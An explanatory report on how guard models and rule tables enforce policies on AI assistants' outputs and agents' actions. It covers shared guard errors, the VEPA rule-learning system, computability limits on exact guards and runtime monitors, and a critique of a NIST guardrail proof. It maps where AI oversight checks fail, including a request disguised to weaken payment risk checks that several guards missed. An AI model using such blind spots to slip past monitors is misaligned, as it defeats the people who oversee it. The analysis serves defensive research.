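Suppose an assistant breaks the policy in 2% of its answers and the guard misses 10% of violations in a general test. If the guard also missed 10% of the assistant's violations, 0.2% of all answers would be violations that reach the user. But if both models apply the same clause incorrectly, the guard might miss half of the assistant's violations, which would raise that share to 1%. A general test can't show this higher miss rate because its violations come from other sources.

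Researchers seem not to have measured how often different guard models miss the same violation. Dou and colleagues describe two cases in which three models from the Qwen family did. In one, a user asked to make a payment system's risk checks less sensitive for certain partners, presenting this as a way to reduce false alarms, and all three models judged the request safe. FinGuard, which is also based on a Qwen model, caught both violations, which suggests that specialised training can remove some shared errors. Dou and colleagues picked these cases to show FinGuard's strengths, so the cases don't indicate how common such errors are.

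Using a guard from another company may also help. Choi and colleagues had models from three developers label their data for this reason. Qwen's model labeled one answer about profiting from delays in currency prices as fraud, while Google's and Anthropic's labeled it as ordinary trading. Rules are more independent, since a $500 limit doesn't depend on how a model interprets the policy, but they lose some of that independence if a model extracts the amount to be checked.

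### Learning rules instead of verdicts

Some learned guards store an operator's corrections as text so that they last. AGrail keeps a safety checklist in ordinary language and revises it after feedback. LiSA keeps more structured notes, tries to resolve contradictions between them, and reuses a note only when confidence in it is high enough. In both, a language model still interprets the notes for every decision, and two notes may contradict each other unnoticed until a case involves both.

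VEPA, the system that Nguyen and colleagues built, turns the corrections into rules. It starts with none and works in rounds:

1. A small language model parses each event into fields, and the active rules allow it, refuse it or abstain.
2. After the round, the system receives the correct decisions for some of the events.
3. A larger language model proposes changes to the rules. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge them.
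4. A program rejects any set that contains an invalid rule or a conflict, and returns an example of the conflict to the larger model.
5. From the sets that pass, the system chooses one that corrects recent mistakes without spoiling too many earlier successes.
6. A rule in the chosen set takes effect only when enough labelled events support it.

If the model proposed the shop's R1 and R2 together, the program would reject them and might return "$50, one day old, final-sale" as an example. The model could then limit R1 to ordinary items. VEPA doesn't use precedence between rules, so every exception has to appear in a rule's conditions.

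Step 5 scores each set on the recent mistakes and on the earlier successes, then picks the set whose lower score is highest. A set with scores of 0.75 and 0.8 would beat one with 0.9 and 0.6.

#### When a rule becomes active

For each rule, VEPA counts the labelled events in its scope that agree with its decision, s, and those that disagree, c. It then describes the plausible values of the rule's true error rate q with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion:

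q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a rule became active when the median of this curve was at most 5%. If no event disagrees, the median is

1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1))

Suppose the model proposes a rule that allows the refunds in cell 5, the shop's one gap. After 12 labelled refunds that all agree with the rule, the median is 5.2% and the rule stays inactive. A 13th agreeing refund lowers the median to 4.8%, and the rule takes effect. With one disagreement, the rule needs about 32 agreeing refunds, and with two it needs about 51. Later disagreements can switch it off again.

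A median of 5% is lenient because it leaves about an even chance that the true error rate is higher. Nguyen and colleagues chose it so that the rule set would grow quickly from limited feedback. Requiring 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% would raise the minimum from 13 agreeing events to 58.

### How well VEPA worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three sets of recorded agent actions with known safe and unsafe outcomes. By the last round, active rules decided about 80% of new events in ASSEBench-Safety, 89% in ASSEBench-Security and 88% in ATBench.

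Decision quality is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". On the events that the rules covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the best alternative, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the best alternative. On a mixture of all three sets, VEPA scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail.

VEPA also forgot less. After updates, 3.8% of decisions that had been correct became wrong, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 8.5% for LiSA.

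The F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.81 suggest that the rules still got roughly a fifth to a quarter of decisions wrong. This kind of F1 is usually close to the share of correct decisions when a test has about as many safe events as unsafe ones. The activation test was supposed to admit rules with error rates of about 5%. One likely reason for the difference is that VEPA partly evaluates a new rule on the events that prompted it. Parser errors may also have contributed.

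Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the program that checks the proposed rules lowered F1 by 0.13, or very roughly 13 more failures per hundred events. Replacing the search among several rule sets with a simpler search lowered F1 by 0.04, and letting every checked rule take effect immediately lowered it by 0.03. This experiment had no fallback and counted every abstention as an error, so the losses reflect both wrong decisions and missing ones.

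#### Where the correct answers came from

The test data supplied the correct decisions for half of the events after each round. A company would need employees to label events with the correct decisions, but they might not have to label many. VEPA still scored 0.79 with labels for only 5% of events, against 0.74 for the best alternative.

VEPA also tolerated some wrong labels. When Nguyen and colleagues reversed 10% of them at random, it scored 0.81 on the events its rules covered. But employees' mistakes are often less random. If everyone in the returns department believes the limit is 60 days when it is 30, their labels will all support the same wrong rule, and more feedback from them will strengthen it.

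#### What the fields can't express

VEPA can't add fields, so without a currency field, no rule it proposes can distinguish £90 from $90. Employees would mark some refunds of "90" as correct and others as wrong, even though every field was the same. VEPA instructs the larger model to explain when the fields can't separate two such events. This could alert the shop to the missing field, which checking the rules alone can't do.

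### Rules first, a learned guard for the rest

Nguyen and colleagues also tested VEPA with a language model as its fallback. When an active rule applied, that rule determined the outcome. Otherwise, the model judged the event, using the rules as guidance. This combination scored higher than all the alternatives on the full set of events from the second round on.

In the shop, a learned guard could use R1 and R3 as guidance when judging the $200 jacket. It could also judge refunds for items of unknown type, gift card purchases, and the promise to collect a wardrobe, provided the shop sends it those events. Learned guards suit cases where a rule would miss an unfamiliar name. When Beno replaced the names of commands and services in the rule descriptions with general terms, the ten strongest models caught nearly the same number of rule matches as before.

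An example with invented numbers shows what this could save. The clothes shop from earlier had 1,100 refund requests a month in cell 5 and would want to approve 990 of them. Each wrongful refusal cost $50, each wrongful payment $200 and each review by an employee $5. Suppose a learned guard wrongly allows 20% of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones, and its fee is too small to matter.

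| How the shop decides cell 5 | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Refuse by default | $45.00 |
| Pay by default | $20.00 |
| Learned guard decides | $6.25 |
| Employee decides | $5.00 |
| Learned guard decides, employee reviews its refusals | $4.63 |

The learned guard is much better than either default but slightly worse than an employee. Using the guard and an employee together is cheapest, because the employee reviews only about 138 requests instead of 1,100. If the guard were less accurate or mistakes cost more, sending every request to an employee would be better.

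#### Gaps that stay closed to the fallback

The learned guard is a fallback that judges only events no rule covers. R1 allows the £90 refund, so the guard never receives it. If the parser reads $1,200 as $1, R1 approves that refund too. R1 would also approve refunds for all seven pairs of $100 shoes, one at a time. R4 refuses a refund for the kettle that broke on day 31, so the learned guard never evaluates that case either.

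The shop could have the learned guard check every event and let either guard refuse. This would catch some of these mistakes, but the learned guard would also wrongly refuse some refunds that the rules correctly allowed. For a bank with few violations, those refusals could easily outnumber the violations it caught.

The parser and the fallback can also fail together. In VEPA's main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite served as both. The fallback received the original text as well as the parsed fields, so it could sometimes catch a parsing error, but it might also misread the text in the same way. Where possible, taking the fields directly from tool calls and company records avoids this problem and saves a model call for every event.

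#### What happens to the guarantee

If the rules refuse by default, the shop can guarantee that every automatic refund met the conditions of a written rule. It loses that guarantee when a learned guard is the fallback, since the guard may approve a refund it classifies as reasonable even though no rule allows it, and might reject the same request the next day. The shop can still guarantee that R2 will stop every refund the parser marks as final-sale, provided R2 takes precedence over R1.

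Limiting what the fallback may do can preserve the stronger guarantee. For example, the learned guard could refuse an uncovered refund or send it to an employee, but never approve one. The jacket would then need an employee every time until the shop wrote a rule for it or a system like VEPA learned one. VEPA probably couldn't learn to approve every request in cell 5, because the shop would refuse one in ten of them and the activation test allows an error rate of only about 5%. It would need fields that separate the good requests from the bad ones. Even for a rule that was always right, collecting 13 labelled events would take over a year if its combination came up only once a month.

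## Which policies a guard can enforce exactly

Rule guards leave gaps, and learned guards make mistakes. Amer and colleagues proved in November 2026 that a guard can avoid both problems for some policies, but that no program can do so for others.

### The condition for an exact guard

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs, and all other outputs as permitted. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and the model's output and always returns "block" or "pass". It is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce and passes every permitted one. Meeting either condition alone is easy. For example, a guard that blocks everything never passes a forbidden output.

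A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the text violates the policy. A ban on the phrase "money-back guarantee" is decidable because a program can search the text for it.

The theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite string of characters. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One direction is short. If an algorithm decides B, the guard can run it and block whatever it identifies as forbidden. For the other direction, suppose somebody already has an exact guard. The following steps then decide whether any text w is forbidden:

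1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until one of them produces w. The search always ends, because the model can produce every string.
2. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
3. If the guard blocks w, it is forbidden. If the guard passes w, it is permitted.

Step 1 is necessary because an exact guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can really give to a prompt.

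An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard, and every guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many outputs, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides B. A guard that blocks every forbidden output can err only by blocking permitted ones, so it must block infinitely many permitted outputs.

The same limit applies to learned guards, since they are programs too, and to guards that make random choices. For an undecidable policy, any randomized guard has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on some output.

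### Policies on each side

Small changes in wording can move a policy from one side to the other.

| Policy | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No banned phrases | yes | a program can search the text |
| Every opening bracket has a closing one | yes | a program can match them up |
| No program that deletes the order records within its first million steps | yes | the guard can run a million steps and see |
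| No program that ever deletes the order records | **no** | the program may run for any length of time first |
| No false statements about adding whole numbers | yes | an algorithm can settle each one |
| No false statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | **no** | no algorithm can settle them all |
| Any fixed policy, if outputs have a maximum length | yes | the forbidden outputs form a finite list |

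The rule about deleting records shows how such proofs work. Suppose the shop's assistant also writes small programs for the staff. Take any program M that never touches the order records, and add a line that deletes them after M finishes. The combined program breaks the rule if and only if M stops. An exact guard could therefore determine whether any such program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

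Amer and colleagues extend this to every policy that judges programs only by what they do, except those that forbid all programs or none. They also consider a policy that forbids messages that lead the recipient to do harm. This policy is undecidable if the recipient carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and they state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

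The result on multiplication follows from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Training the model instead of guarding it would not avoid the limit, because a model that produces only true statements of this kind must leave out infinitely many true ones.

MISRA C, a set of guidelines for programming in C, labels each of its rules as decidable or undecidable. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Does automated enforcement in static analysis provide all you need?*, its 2012 version has 116 decidable rules, 27 undecidable ones and 16 "directives", which a checker can't judge from the code alone. A company could label its rules for AI outputs in the same way, but a rule like "Be polite" is neither decidable nor undecidable until somebody specifies which outputs it forbids.

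The last row of the table covers every model with a limit on the length of its answers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models. But the list could be enormous, since 100 different characters can form 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of exactly 1,000 characters. Somebody would also have to know which texts belong on the list. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can supply a correct guard for every length limit, because anyone could then decide the policy by measuring a text, requesting the guard for its length, and running it.

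### Checking actions instead of text

The second theorem is about *monitors*, which watch a program's actions while it runs and can stop each one before it happens. Here the policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence is forbidden.

This condition is often much easier to meet. To protect the order records, a monitor only has to recognise a deletion when the program attempts one, without predicting whether it ever will. The monitor prevents every deletion and never stops a program that wouldn't have deleted any records. No guard can do both by reading the program beforehand.

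Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, had already drawn this contrast for ordinary software. A check before the program runs can enforce all decidable policies and no others, while a monitor can enforce others by waiting until the prohibited event is about to occur. But the monitor may stop the program halfway through its work. If the program has refunded 50 of 80 customers by then, an employee has to handle the rest. A check beforehand avoids this, but it has to replace an undecidable policy with a stricter one, such as accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps. That also rejects harmless programs that take longer.

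A monitor can also use what has already happened, such as the total refunded so far on the order with seven pairs of shoes. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), typical rules for agents inspect only the current call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. The guard that Sankar and colleagues built also allows rules about the history of calls.

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. An example is "Send no messages after reading a file." The policy "Every approved refund eventually reaches the customer" is not a safety property, because the money might still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because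 it can't stop the deadline from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

Monitors also lose their advantage over guards when the harm is in the text itself. Sending a message is the same action whether or not the message promises to collect a wardrobe free of charge, so a monitor has to evaluate the text, as a guard does. If the collection requires a booking, the monitor can block the booking, but the customer has already read the promise.

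The theorems therefore support checking actions when the harm is an action that software can recognise and stop. Such checks need not make agents less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a test in which fixed checks on actions raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because the checks blocked record changes that would have made a task impossible to finish.

### What the theorems don't show

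A guard can be wrong on infinitely many possible outputs and still make mistakes extremely rarely in use. The first theorem is about possible outputs, most of which no model will ever produce, and it gives no minimum for the average error rate.

Amer and colleagues prove that a guard's error rate can be arbitrarily low, even for an undecidable policy. Some finite set of outputs makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in this set lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. This proves that such a guard exists but doesn't give a general way to build one, since someone still has to determine which outputs in the set are permitted.

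Undecidability proofs also rely on programs that few people would want. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* answers an earlier argument of this type by noting that an AI system solving real problems would mostly run programs that are likely to finish. The shop's small programs are also likely to finish, and the shop could enforce a time limit on them, which would make the rule about deleting records decidable.

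A decidable policy may still take too much computation to enforce. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) show, under cryptographic assumptions, that there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a particular kind of use and a particular adversary, instead of requiring that something never happen. The policy has to specify the adversary because a low average error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how the guard will perform against people who deliberately look for its mistakes.

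### NIST's argument from Gödel

Deliberate evasion is the subject of a broader claim from NIST, the US standards agency. In June 2026 it announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against prompts designed to defeat it. The argument in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

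1. Consider statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less.
2. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs. It prints the first prompt for which a checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. As n grows, this program needs only enough extra space to store the number n, so for large n it is shorter than n. If it ever printed a prompt, it would disprove the statement the checker had just accepted.
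4. The checker therefore never accepts such a proof, although many of the statements are true.

If a shop forbids every prompt that contains the word "refund", a simple word search blocks all of them, even though there are infinitely many. Vassilev's argument applies to these prompts because there are infinitely many, but its conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The statements that the checker can't prove are about the length of programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt breaks the policy. Step 2 even assumes a program that can pick out all the forbidden prompts up to any given length, and that program could serve as an exact guard.

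Vassilev's second version, for models that accept prompts of limited length, has the same flaw. The forbidden prompts then form a finite set, so an exact guard must exist in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test every prompt, but that doesn't prove that every guard fails.

The comparison with Gödel is also looser than NIST's announcement suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A set of guardrails usually isn't a system for proving statements about arithmetic. Some formal systems are complete, including the arithmetic of addition alone and a standard version of Euclidean geometry. The shop's refund rules only compare and add amounts, so they use only arithmetic that algorithms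 can decide.

Franzén, in *Incompleteness Everywhere*, notes that "complete" and "consistent" have both technical and everyday meanings, which helps explain why people apply the incompleteness theorem so widely outside mathematics. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, describes Chaitin's result, which Vassilev uses, as one about the limits of proving complexity, a much narrower subject than guardrails.

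NIST recommends that organisations keep looking for failures, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when one fails. This advice doesn't depend on the proof.

### Why rule tables can be complete but not perfect

A table with finitely many cells can always give exactly one decision in each. The shop could fill in its twelve cells one at a time, and a program could confirm that it had missed none. But Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary guard and determine whether it blocks them all. This is true even of a ban on one phrase, because a guard can be a program of any complexity.

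But the table decides on cells, whereas the policy is about events. Write φ(e) for the cell in which the parser places event e. Even with a perfect parser, a table can enforce policy B exactly only if events in the same cell are either all forbidden or all permitted:

if φ(e) = φ(e′), then e ∈ B if and only if e′ ∈ B

This condition fails when a shop wants to allow a $90 refund but not a £90 one, and its table has no field for currency. Both refunds fall in the same cell, and no single decision is right for both, so the shop has to add a currency field.

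The parser is the other source of error, at least for fields that need a judgement about text. *ActGov* (2026) describes a guard that reduces an agent's history to a finite set of records and then applies fixed rules to them, so its verdicts can be only as good as those records. Yu and colleagues built a guard that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's own claims. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly limits some of its guarantees, which depend on fixed judgements about the facts and do not cover safety in general.

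An undecidable policy can also reappear inside a field. The shop could add a yes-or-no column for whether a program will ever delete the order records, and give every cell a decision. The table would be complete, but no parser could fill in that column correctly for every program. A parser that was never wrong would have to return "unknown" for infinitely many programs, and the shop would still have to decide what to do with those.
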